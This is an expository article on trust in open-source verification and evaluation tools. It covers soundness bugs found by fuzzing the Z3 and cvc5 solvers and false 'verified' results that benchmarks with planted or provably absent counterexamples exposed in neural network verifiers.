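# Who Verifies the Verifiers? Trust in Open-Source Verification and Evaluation Tools

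## What a verification tool claims and what has to be trusted

A verification tool is a program that checks other programs. An engineer gives it software or a trained neural network, along with a precise statement of how it should behave. The tool then looks for a proof that the statement holds for every possible input, or for an input where it fails. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, so a proof that covers every input appeals to people who build aircraft, operating systems and, lately, AI systems. Many of the leading tools are open source, and university groups write many of them. Like other software, these tools have bugs, so anyone who bases a safety claim on a tool's answer needs to know what that answer depends on.

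A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula over numbers, strings and other data and checks whether any values make it true. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example "x − y > 0 and x ≥ 0", for which a solver returns "sat" with x = 1, y = 0 as evidence. It returns "unsat" if no values work and "unknown" if it stops without deciding. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) lists the main uses as verifying software, generating test cases and synthesising programs.

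A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. The usual task is to prove robustness, which means that the network still classifies an image correctly when every pixel may change by up to a small amount ε. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) writes the task as "for all x in C, h(x) > 0", where C is the region of allowed inputs and h(x) is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen such verifiers.

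A proof checker, or kernel, is a small program that goes through a finished proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. Mathematicians use it to confirm theorems, and engineers use it to confirm proofs about compilers and operating systems. It is usually the core of a proof assistant, a larger program such as Lean that helps people write proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, explains that the part that searches for a proof can be as complicated and buggy as you like, because the kernel checks only the result.

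An evaluation tool runs an AI system on tasks and grades the results. Developers and governments use such tools to measure what a model can do. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, for example, an evaluation has a dataset of prompts with target answers, a chain of steps that gives each prompt to the model, and a scorer that marks the output, sometimes by asking another AI model. The institute offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations with Inspect. Evaluation tools produce a score on a sample of inputs, not a proof about all of them. But people rely on that score much as they rely on a proof, and a faulty scorer can mark a wrong answer as correct.

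### Soundness and completeness

A tool is sound if everything it reports as verified is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can settle every case it accepts. These properties are separate, since a tool that answered "unknown" to every case would be sound but useless.

Developers often deliberately give up completeness because it requires too much computation or cannot be achieved. Albarghouthi explains how the difficulty grows with the kinds of formulas allowed. For formulas built from linear inequalities, deciding satisfiability is NP-complete, so in practice hard cases can take exponentially long, though good solvers can handle many large ones. If formulas can include polynomials, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case. If they can also include functions like the exponential and the cosine, no algorithm can decide satisfiability for every formula.

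Some developers give up soundness as well. Kiniry, Morkan and Denby describe ESC/Java2, a checker for Java programs, as neither sound nor complete. Its purpose is to help programmers find certain errors faster than testing or code review would, so an occasional missed error is acceptable, but it is a mistake to read a clean report from such a tool as a proof. Kiniry and colleagues also warn that people who discuss program verification often use the words "sound" and "complete" imprecisely. Albarghouthi uses them in a different but related sense, to describe the formula that represents a network. A sound encoding leaves out none of the network's behaviour, and a complete one adds none. If the formula leaves out some behaviour, a solver can correctly answer "unsat" and the conclusion about the network may still be false.

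A soundness bug is a defect that makes a tool certify something false. Zhou and colleagues stress that a sound design can have an unsound implementation, and researchers have found such bugs in leading SMT solvers and neural network verifiers. A program verifier typically uses an SMT solver to check whether any input can reach an error. If the solver wrongly answers "unsat", meaning that none can, the verifier approves broken code. Mansur and colleagues reserve the word "critical" for this kind of bug. A wrong "sat" is a less harmful false alarm, because the solver normally supplies values that anyone can check against the formula. A solver that crashes, or answers "unknown" when it should be able to decide, wastes the user's time but doesn't lead them to believe anything false.

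### Counterexamples and proofs

To prove a property, a verification tool usually searches for a violation of it. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, each specification describes a counterexample, and a property counts as proven when a verifier shows that nothing fits that description. The tool can either find a counterexample or report that none exists, and these two results deserve very different amounts of trust.

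If the tool reports a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the property, anyone can run the network on that input and look. It makes no difference how the tool found it, or whether its code is any good. (Very close to the limit, rounding can make two computers disagree about the output, but most counterexamples are not that close.)

If the tool reports that there is no counterexample, the user has nothing to run to confirm it. Trying every input is infeasible. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, in which each pixel may stay as it is or move one shade up or down, has 3^784 variants, or about 10^374. The user must therefore trust the answer unless the tool also supplies a certificate, which is a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast and traces it to the hardness of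 the problem. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a form of proof for the absence of counterexamples that always stays short, and in practice such proofs tend to be extremely large. Isac and colleagues count only a handful of attempts to make neural network verifiers produce them.

The first user therefore usually catches a false alarm, but a false "verified" can go unnoticed because people seldom look for errors in a result they welcome. Ladner and colleagues apply the same logic when verifiers disagree. The correct answer is generally unknown, so they place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because a violation can be demonstrated.

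### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, a very common building block of neural networks. Consider two claims about it: that y never exceeds 1.5, and that y never exceeds 0.5.

Interval arithmetic can test such claims with little compute. The tool pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and tracks the lowest and highest value at each step. Under the rules Albarghouthi gives, the tool applies ReLU to both ends of an interval, because ReLU never decreases. It adds two intervals by adding the lower ends together and the upper ends together. A negative coefficient swaps the ends, so if x lies in [0, 1], then −x lies in [−1, 0].

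The first term, ReLU(x), lies in [0, 1]. The second, ReLU(1 − x), does too, because 1 − x lies in [0, 1]. The difference is smallest when the first term is 0 and the second is 1, which gives −1, and largest when the first is 1 and the second is 0, which gives 1. So y lies in [−1, 1].

This proves that y ≤ 1.5 but leaves y ≤ 0.5 undecided, because interval arithmetic often gives a wider range than the network can actually produce. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that computes x − x. Its output is always 0, yet for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic again gives [−1, 1], because it does not track that both terms come from the same x. An upper bound of 1 therefore doesn't show whether y ever exceeds 0.5, and "unknown" is the right answer. A complete tool would continue, for instance by splitting the input range. On [0.9, 1] the same rules put y in [0.8, 1], so every input in that range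 violates y ≤ 0.5.

Suppose one routine computes 1 − x correctly, but the programmer who wrote another, for subtracting one interval from another, copied the pattern for addition and took lower end minus lower end and upper end minus upper end. The tool then computes the range of y as [0 − 0, 1 − 1] = [0, 0], which would mean y is always 0, and reports both claims as verified. The first claim is still true, but the second is false, since x = 1 gives y = 1 − 0 = 1. For all x in this example's range, y equals 2x − 1, so every x above 0.75 is a counterexample.

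This bug is hard to detect. The faulty rule is correct whenever the tool subtracts a single number, so simple tests of the routine would pass. Checking that the lower end of each interval is below the upper end would catch some errors, such as [0, 1] minus [0, 3] giving [0, −2], but it would miss this one because [0, 0] is a valid interval. Testing the midpoint x = 0.5 would also miss it, since y is 0 there, as the tool predicts. The broken tool even looks better than the correct one, because it gives tighter bounds and settles a question that the correct tool leaves open. It would win a contest that counted solved problems, until somebody produced the counterexample x = 1.

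A certificate would have exposed the bug. The proof that y ≤ 1 subtracts the lower bound of 0 on ReLU(1 − x) from the upper bound of 1 on ReLU(x). To justify y ≤ 0.5, the broken tool would have to state that because both terms are at most 1, their difference is at most 0. A checker would reject that step without any information about the tool.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is all the software, hardware and assumptions that must be right for a verdict to be right. In *QED at Large*, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) trace the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security, which reduced the security of a whole system to that of a subset of its parts. It is not always obvious which parts belong to that subset. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer-assisted proof about circuits that sort 11 or 12 items, lists what has to be trusted.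 The search program, which did the heavy computation, is outside the trusted base because a second program checks a certificate of its result. The second program is also outside because a machine-checked proof covers it, but the kernel that checked that proof is inside.

Errors can enter in seven places. The statement to be proved may differ from what people meant. Its translation into the tool's input format may change its meaning. The mathematics behind the algorithm may be wrong. The code may implement the algorithm incorrectly, as with the interval subtraction above. The arithmetic may round a number the wrong way. The compiler may turn correct source code into incorrect machine code, and the hardware may not behave as its manual specifies.

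Of these, the statement is the hardest to avoid trusting. Ringer and colleagues report a distinction that Pollack drew in 1998 between whether a proof follows from the rules of a formal system and whether the theorem means what its readers think it means. A program can answer the first question, but people have to judge the second, and Albarghouthi is among those who consider specification harder than verification. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. Even the strictest, which guards against deliberately deceptive proofs, assumes among other things that there is no human error in the theorem statement.

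Until recently, neural network verifiers had no standard parser to translate problems from the competition's format. Every team wrote its own, according to Ladner and colleagues, and the tools accepted subtly different syntax. A new version of the format, with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers, came out in 2026. Arithmetic is a deeper problem than translation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that a correct bound on a network's output under exact arithmetic does not bound the output of the deployed network, which computes with rounded numbers.

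*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that relies on the Clang compiler to check generated C code. Its developers accept that a bug in Clang could affect soundness, but they consider the risk modest because Clang is well tested and the generated code sticks to a well-understood part of C. They also plan to revisit CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Using it would shrink the trusted base but not eliminate it, because CompCert's proof rests on assumptions of its own. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists them: the kernel of the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), any axioms added to its logic, the step that converts Coq code into a runnable program, and the formal descriptions of C and of the processor.

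An open-source verifier can also depend on closed-source software, whose code outsiders can't read. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, is open source but needs a licence for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on certain problems. Two other entrants run on MATLAB.

*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) puts the general position bluntly: no proof about a real-world artifact is ever fully self-contained, and the trusted base is the main threat to the validity of a formal result. What developers and users can do is make the base smaller, or collect reasons to believe in it. They have six main ways of doing so:

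- Testing runs the tool on large numbers of problems, often generated automatically (fuzzing) and ideally with answers known in advance.
- Comparing tools means giving several of them the same problem and treating disagreement as a sign of a bug (differential testing).
- Certificates let a separate, simpler program check each answer.
- Verified checkers go a step further: somebody proves that the checking program itself accepts only valid proofs.
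- Tool qualification is the evidence an industry standard demands before a tool's output may replace a human check.
- Independent audits bring in reviewers who neither build the tool nor depend on its success.

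## SMT solvers: random testing of Z3 and cvc5

Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4, are the two most widely used SMT solvers. Both are open source, and each has more than half a million lines of code, mostly C++. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers*, a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich (Winterer, 2024), reports that Z3's public bug tracker listed 146 soundness bugs from April 2015 to October 2019, and CVC4's listed only 42 since 2010. Several research groups started fuzzing the solvers around 2019. Between July 2019 and July 2024, Winterer and collaborators alone reported 1,825 bugs, 483 of them soundness bugs.

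A wrong answer is harder to notice than a crash because the tester would need to know the right answer, and determining whether a random formula is satisfiable is the problem the solver is meant to solve. Testers can get around this by constructing formulas whose answers they already know or by comparing the answers of two solvers.

### Building formulas with a known answer

Semantic fusion, which Winterer and two co-authors published in 2020, joins two formulas whose status is known into a new one whose status follows. Take two satisfiable formulas:

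x > 0 and x > 1

y < 0 and y < 1

The first step is to join them with "and". They share no variables, so the result is still satisfiable, but it is also a dull test, because nothing connects the two halves. The second step therefore adds a new variable z, which stands for x + y. It follows that x = z − y and y = z − x. In the third step the program picks some occurrences of x and y at random and replaces them with these expressions:

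(x > 0 and z − y > 1) and (z − x < 0 and y < 1)

Any values of x and y that satisfy the two original formulas also satisfy this one when z = x + y. With x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1, the four conditions become 2 > 0, 2 > 1, −1 < 0 and −1 < 1. All four are true, so a solver that answers "unsat" has a soundness bug.

When both formulas are unsatisfiable, the program joins them with "or" and must add z = x + y as an explicit condition. Otherwise the solver could satisfy the combined formula by choosing a z that doesn't equal x + y. For example, "x > 0 and x < 0" is impossible, but replacing the second x with z − y gives "x > 0 and z − y < 0", which is true for x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0.

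Most of the bugs examined depended on the replacement step. When Winterer took the original formulas behind 50 of the bugs and joined them without replacement, only 5 of the bugs reappeared. The known answers are a weaker point because they came from the two solvers under test. The campaign started from 75,097 formulas, mostly standard benchmarks, and sorted them into satisfiable and unsatisfiable by running Z3 and cross-checking with CVC4. An error that both solvers shared would have produced a wrong label.

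STORM, a fuzzer built by Mansur and colleagues, needs only one starting formula (a "seed"), which doesn't have to be satisfiable. STORM assigns a value to every variable and records which of the seed's sub-formulas are true under those values. It combines the sub-formulas into larger ones with "and" and "not", and works out whether each is true. Finally, it picks some formulas at random and asserts the true ones and the negations of the false ones. Every assertion holds for the chosen values, so a solver that returns "unsat" is wrong.

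One such test reduces to three conditions: not B; not (not A and B); and A. All three hold when A is true and B is false, but one of Z3's simplification routines made it answer "unsat". The logically equivalent formula "A and not B" did not trigger the bug. The Z3 developer responsible for the routine asked which application had produced the original test formula, and suspected a tool from his own PhD.

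STORM rearranges the smallest pieces of a seed but never changes their contents. *DIVER*, by Kim, So and Oh, removes that restriction. It starts from a satisfiable formula and values that satisfy it, changes any part of the formula at random, and keeps the result if the same values still make it true. For example, x = 3 and y = 1 satisfy "0 ≤ y and x = 2 + y". DIVER might replace the first y with (y − 1)/x, which equals 0 for these values, so the new formula is still true.

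Most random changes would make the formula false, so DIVER first calculates the range of values allowed at each position. In the example, it can replace the first y with anything whose value is at least 0, but the second y only with something whose value is 1. DIVER therefore picks the first about a thousand times as often.

### Comparing two solvers

OpFuzz tests solvers with a method called type-aware operator mutation. It swaps one operator in a seed formula for another that accepts the same types of data, then runs two solvers on the result and compares their answers, so it doesn't have to work out the right answer itself. One seed stated that for every integer a there is an integer b with 2b ≠ a. OpFuzz changed "≠" to "=", so the formula now claimed that every integer is even. CVC4 correctly answered "unsat", and Z3 answered "sat".

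When one solver answers "sat" and another answers "unsat", the tester can usually find out which is wrong by substituting the values from the "sat" answer into the formula. If they make the formula true, the "unsat" answer is a soundness bug. If they don't, the "sat" answer is probably wrong.

Comparing two solvers does not reveal a bug when both return the same wrong answer. Winterer gives an example from the semantic fusion campaign in which Z3 and CVC4 both returned "sat" for a string formula that was unsatisfiable by construction. CVC4's error came from an unhandled special case, the conversion of an empty string to a number. Comparison also cannot test features that only one solver supports. Kim and colleagues found a soundness bug in cvc5 with a formula that uses a string-updating function only cvc5 supports.

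### A string bug that lasted almost four years

OpFuzz can swap operators but cannot make a formula longer. Park, Winterer and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Type-Aware Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers*, got past this limit with TypeFuzz, which builds new expressions out of a formula's own parts and substitutes them for old ones of the same type. One of the formulas it led to, issue 5940 on cvc5's bug tracker, looks like this in ordinary notation:

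"B" = replace(substr("A", 0, z), "", replace("B", substr("B", 0, 0), substr("A", 0, z)))

Here substr(s, i, n) returns up to n characters of the string s, starting at position i. The function replace(s, t, u) replaces the first occurrence of t in s with u. If t is the empty string, its first occurrence is at the start of s, so replace puts u in front of s.

Try z = 0:

1. Both substr("A", 0, 0) and substr("B", 0, 0) take no characters, so each gives the empty string.
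2. The inner replace is then replace("B", "", ""), which puts nothing in front of "B" and gives "B".
3. The outer replace is replace("", "", "B"), which puts "B" in front of nothing and also gives "B".

When z is 0, both sides equal "B", so the formula is satisfiable. Negative values of z also work, but any z of 1 or more makes the right-hand side "ABA". Z3 correctly answered "sat". CVC4 answered "unsat", which is the dangerous kind of error.

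Park and colleagues traced the bug back to CVC4 1.5, released in July 2017. It appeared in every later release except 1.6. Several large fuzzing campaigns had tested string formulas since March 2019, some testing nothing else, and all had missed the bug.

Many of the string bugs were in rewrite rules, which a solver uses to simplify a formula before the main search. In another CVC4 bug from the same campaign, a rule was supposed to check whether one string contained another, but the code passed the two strings in the wrong order. Like the faulty interval subtraction in the previous section, this code looked reasonable and gave correct answers most of the time.

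### The campaigns in numbers

Developers have fixed most of the bugs found in the 2019 to 2022 campaigns, and cvc5 has replaced CVC4. Two later projects show how random testing of solvers has changed since then.

Earlier attempts used language models to write test formulas directly, but about half the output was invalid. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead uses GPT-4 to read the solvers' documentation, summarise the grammar of each part of the input language, and write a small program that generates expressions in it. If the solvers reject some of the sample expressions, the model receives the error messages and corrects its program. Fuzzing then needs no further calls to the model. Once4All cuts pieces out of existing formulas, fills the gaps with generated expressions, and compares the results from different solvers, or from different versions of one solver when only that solver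 supports a feature. Developers confirmed 43 of the 45 bugs it reported and fixed 40.

CAST, a continuous fuzzing service introduced in 2026, tests Z3 and cvc5 automatically as programmers change the solvers' code. It uses a smaller set of test formulas that still covers the changed parts. In a 90-day trial with 14,006 runs, it found 42 bugs in the two solvers. Developers confirmed and fixed 33 and dismissed none as invalid.

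| Campaign | Date | Bugs | Soundness bugs | Crashes and other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic fusion | July–October 2019 | 62 confirmed (76 reported) | 39 | 23 |
| Operator mutation (OpFuzz) | September 2019–September 2020 | 963 confirmed (1,254 reported) | 226 | 737 |
| STORM | published 2020 | 29 | 29 | not sought |
| TypeFuzz | January–September 2021 | 189 confirmed (237 reported) | 73 | 116 |
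| DIVER | 2022 | 25 new (21 confirmed) | 12 | 13 |
| Once4All | published 2025 | 45 reported (43 confirmed) | 4 | 41 |
| CAST | published 2026 | 42 found (33 confirmed) | 12 | 30 |

The last column consists largely of crashes and "invalid models", where the solver correctly returns "sat" but gives values that don't satisfy the formula. The mix varies a lot. Crashes made up 35 of Once4All's 45 bugs, whereas DIVER found only 4 crashes alongside its 12 soundness bugs.

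The soundness figures are not strictly comparable. STORM and DIVER test only for wrong "unsat" answers, while the counts for semantic fusion, OpFuzz and TypeFuzz also include wrong "sat" answers. Winterer also gives a higher count for operator mutation, 312 soundness bugs, which apparently includes reports that developers had not confirmed. The well-known figure of 1,254 therefore covers reports of all kinds of bugs, perhaps a quarter of which concerned soundness.

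### The finite-field bug in cvc5

Users also still find soundness bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one that a team came across while testing NAVe, its verifier for zero-knowledge programs. A zero-knowledge program lets someone prove they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data they used. Some blockchain systems that rely on such programs hold tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some identity checks use them to protect personal data.

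A compiler turns such a program into equations over a finite field, a system of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a very large prime. For example, the equation w(w − 1) = 0 forces w to be 0 or 1. To check a safety property, the verifier adds a description of a violation and uses cvc5 to determine whether all the conditions can hold together. A result of "unsat" means that they cannot, so the program is safe.

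TBTL reduced the failure to one equation, 2a + b = 4. It has solutions, such as a = 2 and b = 0, but one of cvc5's finite-field solvers returned "unsat". That solver looks for sums that resemble binary numbers. It treated 2a + b as a two-digit binary number, which can be at most 3, although the formula did not restrict a and b to 0 and 1. The code checked for this restriction, but only just after the step that depended on it. The fix moved six lines, and the cvc5 developers merged it on 27 February 2026.

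This bug could have invalidated a proof. Suppose a programmer tries to guarantee that a number is below 4 by splitting it into two binary digits, but forgets the equations that force each digit to be 0 or 1. An attacker could set a = 2 and b = 0 and pass off 4 as a number below 4. A verifier looking for this flaw would use cvc5 to check whether 2a + b = 4 has a solution, and the faulty solver would have reported that it had none. The bug was most likely to cause trouble where digit constraints were missing, a mistake that verification should catch.

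NAVe and the open-source version of Picus, another verifier for zero-knowledge programs, both use the affected solver. TBTL reports no flawed program that passed verification as a result. Once4All had already found a different bug in cvc5's finite-field code, which dates from 2022. That bug made cvc5 drop a coefficient when adding constants, which produced invalid models.

### Do falling counts mean better solvers?

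No later campaign has come close to OpFuzz's total. One explanation is that the solvers have improved. The best evidence comes from what Winterer calls grammar-based enumeration, which lists formulas from the shortest upwards. The list is fixed, so releases can be compared fairly. Winterer ran the same 8 million formulas on 61 releases of Z3, CVC4 and cvc5 over a six-year period, and the results suggest that recent versions are more correct.

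The other explanation is that each method runs out of bugs it can find. Kim and colleagues gave five older fuzzers the seeds from which DIVER had found its 25 bugs, and ran each fuzzer 30 times for an hour per seed. Together they found 7 of the 25 bugs and none of the 12 soundness bugs. Although the enumeration method's results for recent releases were encouraging, it also found 102 bugs that years of random testing had missed, of which developers confirmed 76. When Sun and colleagues ran six existing fuzzers for 24 hours on recent releases, none rediscovered more than three known bugs, although the releases contained more.

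Both explanations are partly right, but a falling bug count from any single fuzzer is weak evidence that a solver is sound. In the 24-hour runs that Sun and colleagues measured, even the best fuzzers mostly exercised less than half of the solvers' code, partly because the default settings leave many features switched off. The code also keeps changing. Most of Once4All's bugs existed only in the development versions, and one developer admitted introducing a bug in the most recent patch, but three of the Z3 bugs had been there for more than six years. CAST's 12 soundness issues in 90 days suggest that there are more to find. Testing every change, as CAST does, also seems better suited to the problem than occasional large campaigns, provided maintainers have time to deal with the reports.

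### How many of these bugs could affect ordinary users?

Solvers have many optional settings, and a bug that appears only with an obscure option matters less. Of the 483 soundness bugs that Winterer and collaborators reported over five years, 286 occurred in the default modes. The share was lower for DIVER, at 8 of 25 bugs of all kinds. But an option can later become the default. Nearly half of the confirmed Z3 bugs from TypeFuzz were in a new core that users had to switch on, and Z3's developers planned to make that core standard once it was stable.

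A formula that triggers a bug under default settings can still be unrealistic. It is hard to imagine a sensible program producing the string formula above. Fuzzers generate odd combinations on purpose, and none of these campaigns measured how often real verification work runs into the bugs they found. But soundness bugs do affect real applications. Winterer notes that nearly all the soundness bugs known before 2020 were found through applications. The finite-field bug was also found this way in 2026.

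How much these bugs matter also depends on what the solver is used for. Almost two thirds of the confirmed bugs from TypeFuzz involved strings, partly because its seeds covered only strings and arithmetic. String bugs are a concern for tools like Amazon's Zelkova, which checks cloud customers' access policies and includes a string solver. Verifiers for ordinary programs rely more on integer arithmetic and on statements about all values of a variable. OpFuzz found soundness bugs in almost every logic that Z3 supports, including logics with these features.

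### From a wrong answer to a wrong proof

Dafny and F* are programming languages with built-in verification, and Verus verifies Rust programs. All three normally use Z3. The programmer writes down what a function requires and guarantees, and the verifier turns this into formulas for the solver.

Suppose a function should return the absolute value of x but returns x by mistake. To verify that the result r is never negative, the verifier uses Z3 to check whether "r = x and r < 0" is satisfiable. It is, for instance when x = −1, so the verifier should report an error. If a bug made Z3 return "unsat", the verifier would accept the function. It would then also accept other parts of the program that rely on the false guarantee, even if Z3 returned the correct result for every later query.

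Without a certificate from the solver, nothing in this chain would alert the programmer. Running a second solver helps only if it supports the same features and doesn't share the mistake.

Programmers do notice the opposite kind of failure. After an update, a solver may answer "unknown" to a formula that the previous version could settle, so a program that used to pass verification now fails. Winterer and colleagues built a separate tool, Janus, to look for unexpected "unknown" answers, and reported 31 such bugs. User complaints are therefore a poor guide to soundness, because most of the bugs that interrupt people's work do not invalidate their proofs.

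## Neural network verifiers tested against networks with known answers

Testers of SMT solvers can build formulas whose answers they know, but testers of neural network verifiers long had no equivalent. Most problems in the standard collections have no ground-truth label, meaning a correct answer known independently of the tools under test. Researchers usually look for counterexamples with an attack, a program that starts from a random input and changes it step by step to push the network towards a mistake. A successful attack proves that "verified" would be the wrong answer. But if every attack fails and one verifier reports "verified", researchers cannot tell whether it is right.

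In 2023, one set of problems at VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, used vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture borrowed from language models. A verifier called Marabou reported that it had proved every property in the set, and no other entrant could produce a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues recount that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The error was hard to spot because the team that proposed the set had removed most images for which an attack succeeded. The set was still in use in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce a warning from its proposers that it may not reveal soundness bugs.

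As with SMT solvers, comparing verifiers helps only when they disagree, so it can't reveal a counterexample that they all miss. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) generates test problems from an existing network and property, and counts any disagreement between verifiers as a bug. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) shrinks the network that triggered such a bug so that developers can find the cause.

### Hiding a counterexample in a network

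SoundnessBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, uses networks trained to make a mistake at a point chosen in advance. A verifier that reports "verified" for a region containing that point is wrong, regardless of what other tools report.

Each original input is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with a randomly chosen class, 0 or 1. Every network gets 20 such inputs. For ten of them, the program changes every number by 98% to 100% of the permitted amount ε, and the network has to misclassify the resulting point. The other ten have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every problem has one.

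An easily found counterexample would not test the code that constructs proofs, because verifiers often run a quick attack first and skip the proof if the attack succeeds. The network must therefore misclassify the planted point but correctly classify every nearby input that an attack would try. These aims conflict because training a network to be wrong at one point tends to make it wrong around that point too.

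For the first aim, Zhou and colleagues use what they call a margin objective. At the planted point, the training program tries to minimise

max(0, score of the correct class − score of the wrong class + 0.01)

If the correct class scores 2.000 and the wrong class 2.004, the loss is 0.006. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, the loss is zero and training stops widening the lead. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, never reaches zero, so it would keep widening the lead and make the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

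For the second aim, Zhou and colleagues use adversarial training. In each round, the program attacks the current network and then trains it to classify the resulting inputs correctly. Normally, each round trains only on the results of the newest attack. That failed here because correcting the latest mistake often brought back earlier ones. They therefore keep the results of the last 300 rounds for each input, in what they call a perturbation sliding window, and train on all of them together.

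Training needed both the margin objective and a long enough window to keep most counterexamples hidden. In a test on one architecture in four settings, networks trained without the margin objective averaged at most 1.2 hidden counterexamples out of 10, compared with 5.8 to 10 for networks trained with it. When the window covered only 1 or 10 rounds, no counterexample stayed hidden.

After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked the networks much harder, with 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and also with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived, spread over 26 networks of three types: fully connected, convolutional (the classic design for images) and vision transformers. These counterexamples tend to lie just across the boundary between right and wrong answers. In one network where each input may change by 0.5, their average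 distance from that boundary was 0.00026.

### The bugs that SoundnessBench exposed

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers on the networks, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that breaks a hard problem into cases by the states of individual neurons and one that does so by ranges of inputs. They also tested the versions of Marabou from the 2023 and 2024 competitions.

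| Verifier | Networks with false "verified" results | False results on those networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 (splitting neurons), 7 of 10 (splitting inputs) |
| NeuralSAT | The same two | 10 of 10 (splitting neurons), 4 of 10 (splitting inputs) |
| Marabou 2023 | One with tanh, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
| Marabou 2024 | None (cannot run the vision transformers) | 0 |
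| PyRAT | None (cannot run the vision transformers) | 0 |

The failures of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all came from auto_LiRPA, the library both use to compute their bounds, which mishandled some average-pooling layers. Such a layer slides a small window over an image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. On a row of six values, a window three wide produces two averages with a stride of 3, and four with a stride of 1 because the windows overlap. The auto_LiRPA code was written as if stride and kernel size were always equal, and when they weren't, it returned invalid bounds without warning.

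Comparing these two verifiers with each other would have been a poor check, because the shared library led both to the same false answer. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Huan Zhang, who co-wrote SoundnessBench, also co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, so this was partly a case of developers testing their own tool and publishing its failures.

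The cause of Marabou's failures is unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to the quadratic solver in Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. The 2024 version made no false claim on the network that uses tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU. It cannot run vision transformers, however, so the test could not show whether that problem had gone away.

### How much a clean result is worth

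To measure how sensitive SoundnessBench is, Zhou and colleagues put deliberate errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One error shrank the input region and all the intermediate ranges the verifier computes. On the four networks tested, the benchmark revealed this error only after the ranges had shrunk by at least 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool. Another error discarded random cases while the verifier was splitting a problem, and the verifier made a false claim only after losing 38% to 45% of them.

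These thresholds are surprisingly high. Every planted point lies within 2% of the edge of its region, so a verifier that ignores the outer 5% excludes all of them and could easily report "verified". The likely reason it doesn't is that these networks are too hard to verify in the time allowed, even with somewhat faulty bounds. Correct tools often verify few of the problems without planted counterexamples. PyRAT verified none of these on the average-pooling and tanh networks, so it may have avoided false claims there only because it never finished a proof. SoundnessBench could miss a subtle soundness bug for the same reason.

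The benchmark will also become less useful as attacks improve, because its counterexamples are hidden only from current attacks. Some verifiers already find a few of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest retraining the networks against each new attack. A version for the 2026 competition has two larger networks, with up to 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 inputs.

Some errors can be detected without a planted counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe a check in the verifier ACT that runs a network on sample inputs and tests whether the values stay within ACT's computed bounds. A single value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong. The check works on any network, but correct bounds are often much wider than necessary, so it misses mistakes that narrow the bounds without excluding any value the network can produce.

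### Networks that are robust by design

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. Their program, VeriStress-GT, builds networks that provably have no counterexamples. They used its nine construction methods to make 225 problems.

The simplest method starts with a layer that removes all variation in the input. For an input x that may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, take

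t + ReLU(0.3 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.7)

Both ReLU terms are 0 throughout the permitted range, so the result is always the constant t. The network that follows therefore always receives the same value and gives the same answer. The label stays correct however deep or complicated the tester makes that network.

A harder construction exploits a weakness of many verifiers, which at first treat neurons as if they were independent. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and take two neurons, ReLU(0.1 + x) and ReLU(0.1 − x). The two bracketed expressions always add up to 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more. If the score of the correct class is the larger of the two neurons and every other class scores 0, the network is right for every x. Interval arithmetic can't prove this because it bounds each bracketed expression separately, between −0.9 and 1.1, and so each neuron between 0 and 1.1. These bounds allow the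 impossible case in which both neurons are 0. The full construction has up to 128 such pairs and uses the lowest-scoring pair. PyRAT proved all 14 problems of this type, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

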